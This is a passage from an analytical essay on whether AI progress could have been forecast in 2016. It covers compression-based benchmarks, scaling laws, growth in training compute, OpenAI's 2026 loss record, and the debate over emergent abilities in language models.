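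The top of the range, 1.3 bits per character, was a poor threshold because it assumes that people predict as badly as Shannon's data allow. At the Treebank's 5.6 characters per word, it equals a perplexity of 155, while the bottom of the range, 0.6 bits, equals a perplexity of 10. A 2012 model based on counts of five-word sequences was already within that range, at 141, though no one would say that a table of word counts understands the news.

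As with Switchboard and SQuAD, the forecast date for human-level performance depends heavily on which human figure one uses. The 2013 line for the Wikipedia extract reaches 1.3 in December 2016 and 0.6 in April 2023. Gwern put human performance at about 0.7, which the line reaches in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. The close match is mostly luck, because the 2015 line reaches 0.7 in autumn 2020 and the 2011 line in spring 2028, and Gwern chose 0.7 in 2020, after GPT-3.

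The texts also differ. Shannon's subjects guessed ordinary prose written with 26 letters and a space. The Wikipedia extract uses 205 symbols, each of them a byte, so a single Chinese character counts as several. Capital letters and foreign words make the extract harder to predict, but Graves noted that its markup is easier to predict than prose. Nobody could say in 2016 which effect was larger.

The text8 version is closer to Shannon's text because it uses the same 27 symbols. Networks also scored about 1.3 bits per character on it in late 2016, and Transformer-XL reached 1.085 in January 2019. That drop of about 0.2 bits was smaller than the 0.32 on the full extract, so part of the apparent progress there probably came from better prediction of markup and other material that is not plain English.

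A more basic problem is that an average over characters gives little weight to the mistakes people notice most. Gwern gives the example of a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things". A model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random uses one extra bit on that word. That is 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters, and it would hardly affect the score for a page with only one such pronoun. A model can thus be very close to human performance in bits per character and still write things that no person would.

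### The argument that compression requires intelligence

Hutter and Mahoney set up the prize because they believed that compressing text well requires intelligence. Mahoney had proposed text compression as a test for AI as early as 1999.

Mahoney's argument starts from the equivalence of compression and prediction. An ideal compressor of human writing would have to know how probable every possible string of text is, including questions followed by answers. For a question *q* and a possible answer *a*, it could then calculate

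$$P(a \mid q) = \frac{P(qa)}{P(q)}$$

where *qa* is the question followed by the answer. By choosing answers according to these probabilities, it would reply as a person would, and could pass a Turing test. Someone who could compress text perfectly would therefore already have solved conversation. Hutter had a more general reason. In his mathematical theory of intelligence, an ideal agent predicts its surroundings by giving most weight to the shortest programs that could have produced what it has seen so far, and finding short descriptions of data is what a compressor does.

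The formula is correct, and it describes fairly well how people later used GPT-3, which answers a question by continuing the text. But it concerns a perfect predictor, so a forecaster could not use it to judge how close a model at 1.3 bits per character is to that standard.

Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives an account of what a program learns as its predictions improve. A program that has learned nothing needs 8 bits for each byte. Learning letter frequencies lowers that to about 5, spelling to 3 or 4, and associations between words to below 3. At about 2 bits, the sentences it generates begin to make sense. Further improvement increasingly depends on harder problems, such as working out who is still alive in a story or whether ice cream in a freezer melts. On this view, the last few tenths of a bit account for most of what people mean by understanding, so a small improvement near the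 end can matter more than a large one at the start.

Gwern wrote this after seeing GPT-3 and admitted that the argument had not seemed convincing before. Gwern had thought that a model might need more text than exists, or might keep memorising facts and phrases without ever learning to reason. Gwern also listed Hutter's ideal agent among the methods that solve AI in theory but would need impossibly large computers.

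Others had raised doubts before the cut-off. In a 2011 paper that Gwern quotes, Collobert and colleagues noted that people predicted text only about 0.2 bits per character better than simple models based on letter sequences. They asked whether a system could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" from such a small difference. Graves thought more text or a larger network might make the output more realistic, but called it futile to expect meaningful language from a machine that had never experienced the world that language describes.

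PAQ8 was harder to reconcile with the argument. It compressed the Wikipedia extract better than any network on Eckersley and Nasser's list, but it could do nothing else. A sceptic in 2016 could fairly have said that the best compressor showed no sign of intelligence. A supporter could have replied that PAQ8 did badly on the Treebank, where Graves cites a perplexity of 131, about twice that of the best network in 2016, but this only shows that networks learned more from a small text. The available evidence could not settle whether further progress would bring understanding, though it probably favoured the sceptic.

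### Would a forecaster have chosen this series?

Compression looks like an obvious choice of measure today. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that progress in training better compressors is key to understanding the progress of AI, and that developers should use perplexity to compare their models. Hutter and Mahoney held a similar view, but Pachocki has twenty more years of evidence for it.

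A forecaster in 2016 had some good reasons to make the same choice. The series were among the longest for language, and unlike accuracy on LAMBADA or the Winograd schemas, they had moved steadily and were still well away from both floor and ceiling. They also needed no labelled data, so they could in principle continue on any amount of text. Speech recognisers and translation systems already relied on models of this kind. There was also a little evidence that gains carried over to other tasks. When *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* put the component it had found on the Treebank into Google's translation system, the English–German BLEU score rose by 0.5 points without further tuning. Only the component's design carried over, because Google still had to train the system on translations.

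Most researchers used the series mainly to show that a new network design was better than an old one. The search program used the Treebank this way, along with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Eckersley and Nasser included both the Treebank and the Wikipedia extract in their collection, and called prediction "one way" to see how well machines model language. They did not suggest that these two series would matter more than reading comprehension or chatbot contests. A forecaster who gave every language series in the collection equal weight would have learned little from these two.

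Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that abilities like GPT-3's would appear when they did. To pick these series in advance, a forecaster would have had to accept the compression argument on theoretical grounds, when the visible evidence for it was weak. The forecaster would also have had to choose between the two texts. The Wikipedia extract was the natural choice for a follower of Hutter and Mahoney, and most of its trend lines put GPT-2's score within fourteen months of the actual date. The Treebank was the better-known test, and two of its three trend lines on the log scale would have put GPT-3's score in 2028 or 2029.

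## Extending trends by data and model size instead of by year

The Treebank and Wikipedia trend lines had the year on the horizontal axis, but language models improve because researchers train them on more text, build larger networks, use more computing power or find better methods. A forecaster can therefore measure how a model's error falls as an input such as training text grows, and separately estimate how much of that input researchers will use and by when.

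For the first part, researchers usually fit a power law. If *m* is the amount of training data, the error is

$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha\, m^{-\beta} + \gamma$$

where α sets the overall level, β sets the steepness and γ is the error that no amount of data can remove. If γ is small enough to ignore, every tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same percentage, and the results lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Researchers now call a fitted formula of this kind a scaling law.

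### Evidence available by the end of 2016

The idea of plotting error against data was fifteen years old by 2016. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, complained that researchers still developed and compared most language methods on a million words or less, although hundreds of billions of words were online. They chose a task in which a program picks the right word from a set that people confuse, such as "to", "two" and "too". Nobody has to label the training data, because any well-edited text already contains the right word. They trained several standard methods on growing portions of a billion-word collection, and accuracy was still rising at the largest size. The Penn Treebank, which was still widely used in 2016, was the kind of test they objected to, because it had only 930,000 training words.

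Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) went much further at Google, training language models for translation on up to 2 trillion words and punctuation marks. Each model was a table of up to 300 billion word sequences, spread over many machines. When a sequence was missing from the table, the program used a shorter one and applied a fixed penalty, a crude rule they named Stupid Backoff. With enough data, this rule worked nearly as well as the best standard method. BLEU rose by roughly half a point with each doubling of news text, and by less with general web text.

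That is a usable slope, but a forecaster who relied on it would have missed the neural systems. At half a point per doubling, the jump of 5.6 points in English–German translation in 2016 would have required more than 2,000 times as much text. (The half-point figure comes from a different language pair, so this is only a rough comparison.)

The most relevant evidence came from the One Billion Word benchmark, a collection of news sentences in random order with about 800 million training words. In February 2016 Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google lowered the best perplexity for a single model from 51.3 to 30.0 with a large LSTM. Their smaller networks, with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 memory units, had perplexities of 54.1, 48.2 and 43.7, so each doubling cut the bits per word by 2.5% to 3%. At that rate, a network with 8,192 units would have a perplexity of about 36. Google's network of that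 size had a perplexity of 37.9, or 32.2 with a safeguard against memorising.

So a forecaster could have extended a trend line by model size before the cut-off, and it would have worked reasonably well over a fourfold increase in size. But the benchmark would have been a poor guide to what came later. GPT-2 scored 42.2 on it in 2019, worse than Google's model from three years earlier. The benchmark's sentences are shuffled, which removes the connections between consecutive sentences that GPT-2 had learned to use.

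### The power laws of 2017

The systematic measurements came a year too late, in December 2017, when Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained leading networks from four fields on subsets of the data, each about twice as large as the one before. For each subset they searched for the network size that gave the lowest error on a fixed set of held-out examples. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time. For word prediction, the subsets ranged from 0.1% to 40% of the One Billion Word text.

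Power laws fitted the results in every field, but their steepness varied widely. The last column below shows how much of the error would remain after a thousandfold increase in data, if the line continued and γ were zero.

| Task | β | Error left after 1,000 times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 64% |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 52% |
| German–English translation | 0.128 | 41% |
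| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 13% |
| ImageNet, top-5 error | 0.488 | 3% |

The rows use different measures of error, so small differences between them mean little. Because some of ImageNet's labels are wrong, its error would also stop falling well before it reached 3% of its starting value.

A forecaster in 2016 could have taken the shape of the curve from theory, which had predicted power laws since the 1990s, but would have needed experiments to estimate its steepness. The theory usually gave a β of 0.5 or 1. Even at 0.5, a thousandfold increase in data leaves only 3% of the error, while Hestness and colleagues' measurements for next-word prediction imply that 64% remains. Before the cut-off, the relevant experiments were scattered. Hestness and colleagues write that Banko and Brill's results appear to follow a power law too, and they cite a similar pattern in Baidu's earlier speech recogniser.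 *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) lists a few more observations, the oldest from 2015, and notes that even Hestness and colleagues did not give a way to predict the error of a particular model.

Hestness and colleagues measured a small scaling exponent for language models and concluded that the models would need significantly more data to improve significantly. They were right about how much prediction would improve. But if the last few tenths of a bit of loss matter most, as Gwern later argued, readers would have been wrong to take the small exponent as a sign of slow progress in general.

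### A thousand times more text

Suppose a model predicts words with a perplexity of 64, or 6 bits per word, and researchers train a suitably larger version on a thousand times as much text. With the exponent for word prediction,

$$6 \times 1000^{-0.0656} \approx 6 \times 0.636 \approx 3.8 \text{ bits per word}$$

which is a perplexity of about 14. Halving the loss to 3 bits would take about 39,000 times as much text.

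The answer depends on γ, which nobody knew. If 2 of the 6 bits were unavoidable and the same exponent applied to the other 4, the thousandfold increase would reduce the loss to 4.5 bits, a perplexity of 23. The floor is still uncertain. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists an unknown floor among the difficulties that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged in using loss to set limits on AI development.

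The formula also assumes that the additional text resembles the test. GPT-2 learned from roughly ten thousand times as much text as the Treebank provides. For that much text, the power law predicts that perplexity would fall from the 2016 record of 62.4 to below 10, but GPT-2 scored 35.8. The prediction is presumably far too low because the Treebank's format put GPT-2 at a disadvantage. Most of the Treebank trends extended by year had the opposite error and predicted a higher perplexity than GPT-2 achieved.

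Turning the forecast into a date requires an estimate of the computing power needed. Hestness and colleagues found that the best network size grew roughly as the 0.69th power of the amount of data, so a thousand times more text needs a network about 117 times larger. Training computation is roughly proportional to the amount of text multiplied by the size of the network, so it would grow about 117,000 times, or about 17 doublings.

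If research budgets had stayed constant while chip performance per dollar doubled every two years, the 17 doublings would have taken 34 years, until 2050. If the computing power of the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, they would have taken less than five years, until autumn 2021. The second date was much closer to what happened, since by 2020 GPT-3 had already been trained on 300 billion word fragments, a few hundred times the training text of the One Billion Word benchmark.

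### The growth of training runs

The figure of 3.4 months comes from a chart that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published at OpenAI in 2018. They estimated the computing power used to train notable AI systems and found that the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, in 2017.

A determined forecaster could have assembled most of this chart by the end of 2016 from published papers, though many described their hardware only vaguely. The forecaster would have had more trouble believing that the growth would continue. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing about 11.5-fold a year, and better chips provide only about a 1.4-fold increase, so spending would have to rise about eightfold a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $10,000 to $44 million in four years. The forecaster also had to guess that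 companies would spend the money on text, when the largest run on the chart had trained a system to play a board game.

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI added a formula for computing power. They trained Transformers of many sizes, up to about 1.5 billion parameters, on web text. When the other inputs did not limit it, the loss fell as a power law in each input, with exponents of 0.076 for the number of parameters, 0.095 for the amount of data and 0.050 for computing power. The last exponent means that ten times more computing power cuts the loss by about 11%. A few months later GPT-3 extended the range of computing power about a hundredfold, and its loss was close to the trend.

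This was a real forecast, and a good one, but it predicts loss from computing power without predicting when that power will be available. Someone who knew the exponent of 0.050 in 2016 would have expected the loss to fall by less than 2% a year if budgets stayed constant, and by more than 11% a year if computing power grew at the pace in Amodei and Hernandez's chart. The assumption about spending mattered far more than any refinement of the curve.

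### LSTMs and Transformers

Also missing was a type of network that would make good use of the extra computing power. In 2017, the choice of network seemed to have almost no effect on the slope. Hestness and colleagues tried LSTMs with two and four layers, as well as recurrent highway networks, the type that had set records on the Wikipedia extract. One network might do slightly better than another at every data size, but all improved at the same rate as the data grew. They wrote that they had yet to find anything that changed the exponent.

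All three were recurrent networks, though, and Transformers make better use of long context. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as Transformers did. But LSTMs gained little from context beyond about 100 tokens, while Transformers kept improving, so the LSTMs fell behind later in the passage.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much more computing power an LSTM needs to match a modern Transformer. The factor was 7.9 at a loss of 3.4 and 29 at the harder target of 2.5. Extending this trend to the largest amounts of computing power in use in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. By contrast, switching to a better training procedure, or from an early Transformer to a modern one, seemed to bring the same proportional gain at every scale.

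A forecaster who extended an LSTM's curve would therefore have overestimated the computing power needed, and the error would have grown with the length of the forecast. A factor of 77 is a little over six doublings, which would take more than twelve years with constant budgets but only 21 months at the pace of the 2018 chart. Rapid growth in spending would thus have greatly reduced the timing error caused by assuming the wrong network.

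The same finding makes it harder to treat better methods as a separate trend. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023 on the Treebank and WikiText. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given perplexity had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. They attributed a 60-fold gain to the Transformer. This looks like a second steady trend that a forecaster could multiply by the growth in computing power.

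But a rate like that adds up to a gain of tens of thousands of times over the period, and when *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested individual innovations on small models, they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from the Transformer's advantage, which is large only at large training scales. Most of this measured progress in methods would not have appeared without larger training runs, so the growth in training runs and the progress in methods can't simply be multiplied together.

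The estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Patel and Han suggest that better models mattered mainly because they made larger training runs possible. As networks grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and much research on network design has tried to remove these obstacles. An estimate of how much computing power a method saves does not include that contribution.

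### The loss record of 2026

Companies rarely publish the loss of their best models, so for several years outsiders could not check whether the curves were still falling. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that headlines in late 2024 announced that scaling was dead, and that many people saw the release of GPT-4.5 the following February as confirmation. In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's own record of the loss, measured as the natural logarithm of perplexity and averaged over word fragments of the company's code that the models had not seen in training.

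GPT-3.5 had a log perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 reduces perplexity from 2.7 equally likely choices to 2.1.

In this record, Cotra and Denain, at the evaluation organisation METR, found loss falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A forecast from the record therefore depends on which period is used to set the pace. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier pace of 0.022 a year, and between five and six months at the later pace of 0.156 a year. It would take a little over a year at the pace of a straight line from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, which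 falls by about 0.06 a year.

Even the slow period was not a steady trend. The difference of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 equals three and a half years of change on the earlier trend line. After that, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and then a rapid fall in loss from GPT-5.3 onward. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model released between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 in 2026. GPT-4.5 was therefore well ahead of its date on the loss chart, as a forecast based on size would suggest, although many people took it as evidence against scaling.

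A power law does not produce such a bend by itself. If computing power grows by a constant factor each year, the loss falls by a constant percentage, so the yearly drop should slowly shrink. For the drop to grow sevenfold, OpenAI must have started expanding its training runs or improving its methods or data much faster, or changed something that affects the measurement. As a rough estimate, the 2020 exponent of 0.050 implies that computing power and efficiency together grew about 1.6-fold a year before the bend and nearly fiftyfold a year after it. Code may follow a steeper curve than web text, which would make both factors smaller.

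Growth of that kind is easier to explain as catching up than as a lasting new pace. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power in a few months. The user treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to be certain. It fits the position of GPT-4.5, and it would mean that the steep line can't be extended for long. But nobody outside OpenAI can test it properly without knowing how much computing power was used for each point. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asks for the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis.

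The measurement is open to question. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data, and that the chart may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. Recent models may also have trained on more code, which would make a code test overstate their overall improvement. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that, for 19 models with downloadable weights, perplexities on code, web text and a mixture of other material agreed closely. This offers some reassurance, though OpenAI's models could differ.

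Loss also accounts for less of AI progress than it did for GPT-3. Companies now follow pretraining with extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Ivanov estimated that models with the same perplexity gained 6.9 points a year on such an index, about half of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. A perfect forecast of loss would therefore have missed around half of the best open models' recent progress.

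Loss is still useful within pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer at Anthropic, published the company's loss curve in December and described loss as a way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Forecasting which abilities the model will have is a separate problem. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (quoted by Mowshowitz) observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's scale.

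## Why no series measured one system doing many tasks

Even an accurate forecast of a model's loss is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. The test scores of 2016 could not supply the missing information, because each series tracked successive systems that researchers had built for one test.

### From one system per test to one system for many

In 2016, a research group that wanted a program to answer questions about a passage would collect thousands of passages with questions and answers, design a neural network to suit the format, train it on most of the examples and test it on the rest. A translation group did the same with pairs of sentences. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), which introduced GPT-2, still called this the dominant approach and described the resulting systems as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists".

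A typical SQuAD system could only mark where an answer started and ended in a paragraph. Nobody could ask it to translate the paragraph instead, because it had no way of receiving the request. In symbols, it estimated

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$$

whereas a general system has to estimate

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$$

since the same paragraph may call for a summary, a translation or an answer. Radford and colleagues pointed out that the task can be written in words, just like the input and the output. "Translate to French", an English sentence and its French version then form one string of text, and a language model already assigns probabilities to strings of text.

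Researchers got there in stages, each of which moved more of the work from the individual task to general text.

| Method | What the system learns from general text | What each task still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (from about 2013) | Numbers that represent single words | A network design and labelled examples |
| Pretrained recurrent networks (from 2015) | Representations of words in context | Usually a network design, and labelled examples |
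| GPT and BERT with fine-tuning (2018) | Almost the whole network | Typically thousands of labelled examples |
| GPT-2, zero-shot (2019) | The whole network | A written cue |
| GPT-3, few-shot (2020) | The whole network | Typically 10 to 100 examples in the prompt |

Fine-tuning still left researchers with a separately adjusted copy of the model for each test. The last two rows are the only ones in which one unchanged network is used for every test.

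A model can learn to translate without anyone setting out to teach it, because ordinary web pages contain demonstrations of many tasks. Radford and colleagues found a page where a man says he hates the word "perfume" and that it sounds better in French, as "parfum". A model that predicts that last word well has learned a little French vocabulary.

### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do

Radford and colleagues got GPT-2 to summarize a news article by putting "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for a short version, after the article and letting the model continue. On CoQA, a test in which a program answers a series of questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 F1, compared with about 89 for people. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems, which had learned from more than 127,000 examples.

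Its other results were much weaker. Its summaries scored 21.4 on a measure of word overlap, compared with 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. Its English–French translations scored 5 BLEU, slightly worse than replacing each word using a dictionary. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) acknowledged that such scores were far from the best. Still, the summary score fell by 6.4 points without the "TL;DR:" cue, so the model was responding to the request.

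Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used the same basic method to train GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger, and never adjusted its parameters for a particular test.

| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Best system trained for the test |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| SuperGLUE (eight language tests) | 71.8 | 89.0 |
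| English–French translation (BLEU) | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading, some questions unanswerable) | 69.8 | 93.0 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| WiC (same word, same meaning?) | 49.4 | 76.1 |

The rival system on TriviaQA could look up documents, and GPT-3 could not. On WiC, GPT-3 did no better than guessing.

GPT-3's SQuAD 2.0 score was slightly above the best result in the 2018 paper that introduced the test, and 23 points below the record. Anyone who followed only the record scores on that test would not have noticed GPT-3. A series of record scores leaves out a system that can do twenty tasks but holds the record on none, even if every other system can do only one of them.

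### The empty entry in EFF's collection

Eckersley and Nasser were aware of this gap in 2017. They noted that one person can do a very wide range of tasks, and they created a problem category for systems that could do the same. The metric was "Solve all other solved problems in this document, with a single system". They marked the problem unsolved and recorded no scores for it.

The entry was pass or fail, so it could not have shown gradual progress. GPT-3 would have failed it too, since the collection includes tests on photographs and Atari games. A graded version would have been easy to define, for example as the share of tests on which one system comes within ten points of the record. But in 2016 almost every system would have met that standard on only one test or a few closely related ones, so a forecaster would have seen a flat line near zero.

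Eckersley and Nasser also seem to have looked for generality mainly in games. Their subproblem under transfer learning, which means applying what a system learned in one setting to another, concerns arcade games. A note in their code suggests testing whether a program can play Galaga well after training on Xenon 2. They put next-word prediction in a different part of the collection and did not connect it to transfer learning.

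If someone had thought of the connection in 2016 and prompted the language models of the day with questions and translation exercises, the results would probably have been discouraging. The smallest of the four models in the GPT-2 paper, with 117 million parameters, did no better on factual questions than a program that always gives the most common answer to each type of question and is right 1% of the time. Radford and colleagues concluded that language models beat trivial methods on tasks like question answering and translation only once they are large enough.

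### Early hints

Still, a forecaster who read widely could have found signs before the cut-off that a model trained on text might serve many purposes. In 2015 Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google trained recurrent networks on unlabelled text before training them to classify text, which made the classifiers more accurate. In 2016 another Google team did much the same for networks that turn one text into another, such as translators. These papers showed that pretraining helped with more than one kind of task. But each finished system still did only one task and needed labelled examples, so pretraining looked like a technique for raising scores.

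Translation researchers came closer to a single system for many tasks. In November 2016 Melvin Johnson and colleagues at Google trained one network on many language pairs, adding a marker to each input to specify the target language. The network could then translate between some pairs for which it had seen no examples, which they called zero-shot translation. The input now included the request, as it later did with GPT-2. However, the network had learned from professionally translated or otherwise matched sentences, and it could only translate.

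A chatbot that Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le built in 2015 was in some ways the most suggestive case. They trained a network on conversations, and it answered some factual questions from what it had learned. No benchmark series recorded this ability. According to Radford and colleagues, such work reported only qualitative results because no good dataset existed for measuring them.

The best-known hint came in April 2017, three months too late for the hindcast. OpenAI researchers trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its internal units tracked whether a review was favourable, although nobody had labelled the reviews for that purpose. This was good evidence that prediction alone can produce a useful skill, but weaker evidence of generality. Knowing a reviewer's opinion obviously helps predict the rest of the review, and the researchers had chosen text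 full of opinions.

A forecaster could also have looked at multitask training, in which researchers teach one network several labelled tasks at once, but this would have suggested that a system able to do many tasks was a long way off. Even by early 2019, Radford and colleagues counted only 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and training goal in the two most ambitious attempts. Because a system needs hundreds or thousands of examples to learn one task, they reasoned that it might need as many combinations to generalise to new tasks. They doubted that researchers could create enough.

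I would not be surprised if a well-read forecaster had given a general text-trained model a modest chance of appearing within five years.

 The evidence supported that much, but it gave no date and no indication of how many tasks the model would handle.

### From loss to skills

Even if a forecaster in 2016 had known that a model would reach a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, as GPT-3 later did, they would have had no curves for converting that figure into scores on most other tests.

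The GPT-2 paper made it possible to draw some of these curves, because it reports results for models of four sizes. The smallest had a Treebank perplexity of 65.9 and supplied 46.0% of the missing words on LAMBADA, and the largest had 35.8 and supplied 63.2%. A line through these two results, with perplexity in bits per word and accuracy in log-odds, gives 76.6% for a model with GPT-3's perplexity. Brown and colleagues measured 76.2%. (A line in raw accuracy gives 79.0%.)

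This is a very good forecast, but LAMBADA is a favourable case because these models learn to supply the next word, which is what the test requires. The two papers may also have scored the test slightly differently. No one could have predicted from the line how accuracy would change when Brown and colleagues put worked examples with blanks in the prompt. GPT-3's accuracy rose to 86.4%, while the smallest model's fell by almost 20 points.

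Later in 2020 a forum writer tried the same approach on most of GPT-3's tests. They grouped the tests into categories, rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero, and fitted S-shaped curves relating the scores to each of the eight GPT-3 models' loss. Most categories improved at similar rates, but scores hardly rose until the largest models on arithmetic, unscrambling words and ANLI, a set of logic questions that people had written to fool language models.

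Google's PaLM, a model with three times as many parameters as GPT-3, provided a test of the trend in 2022. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, the same writer found that its average score was on the trend. Its scores were above the trend on SuperGLUE, on it for common sense and reading, and below it for factual questions, Winograd-style questions and sentence completion. The writer didn't rely much on the average, because the weighting of the tests was arbitrary and the maximum scores were partly guesses. Google had also improved its training methods since GPT-3, so a result on the trend may have been a little disappointing. When the writer added GPT-4 in 2023, with only four tests to compare, the average was again close to the trend, with one test above it and two below.

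Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested the idea more systematically, using 36 model sizes from 11 model designs. It estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, then fitted S-curves to the weaker models' scores to predict the stronger models' scores. For averages over many tasks, predictions across a tenfold increase in computing power were off by 6 percentage points. For single tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the error was below 10% in over half of cases but far larger in some.

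Averages are easier to predict partly because errors on different tasks cancel out. If the forecast for each of *n* tasks has a typical error of σ, and the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the typical error for the average score is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With invented values of 15 points, 25 tasks and a correlation of 0.1, this gives 5.5 points. An average can also rise smoothly even if scores on individual tasks jump at different times. A forecaster may then be able to predict roughly how many more tasks the next model will manage, but not which ones.

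Epoch AI also found that prediction works only after some progress has happened, and a forecaster in 2016 had no progress in general ability to work from. The ability scores that Pimpale and colleagues forecast in 2025 also depend on earlier test results, so they do not solve this problem.

The forum writer nost (2021) argued in *larger language models may disappoint you* that few-shot scores mix two abilities, doing a task and working out from the prompt which task to do. Larger models improve at both, so a curve from loss to few-shot scores may also overstate the growth in the underlying skill. As evidence, nost pointed out that GPT-3 often only matched a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller.

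The comparison is fair for measuring skill on those tests. But working out the task from a prompt is a large part of what makes a system general, so it seems wrong to treat it as noise. nost also expected larger language models to be no smarter in kind than GPT-3 or even GPT-2. The mathematical results of 2026 contradict that, although the models that produced them had learned from much more than text prediction.

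### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On MMLU, for example, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better on average than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

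WiC is their most striking example for a forecaster, because even GPT-3's own developers misjudged why the model failed the test. Brown and colleagues suggested that the model's design might be at fault, and proposed training one of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later scored above chance with the same general design as GPT-3 and about eight times the training computation.

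Scale could also change which techniques worked. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before answering, helped with mathematical word problems only in models with around 100 billion parameters. But such thresholds are not fixed. One team found that training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters worse and those with about 100 billion better, but another team soon got a similar method to work in smaller models of a different design.

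In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.98, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 17%, 59% and 90%. Counting only complete answers therefore makes steady progress on individual digits look like a sudden leap.

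This explains GPT-3's arithmetic fairly well. Its second-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got less than 10% of three-digit additions right, and the full model got 80% right. But Wei and colleagues list three-digit arithmetic as emerging at 13 billion parameters, so even where the jump appears depends on what score counts as having the ability.

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were already giving the correct answers higher probability while their accuracy stayed near zero or chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete because it did not let them predict at what size accuracy would start to rise. A forecaster can calculate that for a five-digit sum from the accuracy per digit, but nobody has an equivalent formula for a task such as deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two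 sentences.

Later work has not fully settled the dispute. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their pretraining loss and found that on some tests scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, still describes abrupt improvements on particular tasks, which are hard to foresee from smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues seem right that many jumps disappear under a finer measure, but a forecaster also has to know what value of that measure corresponds to success, as with perplexity on LAMBADA.

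### Gradual improvement or a change of kind

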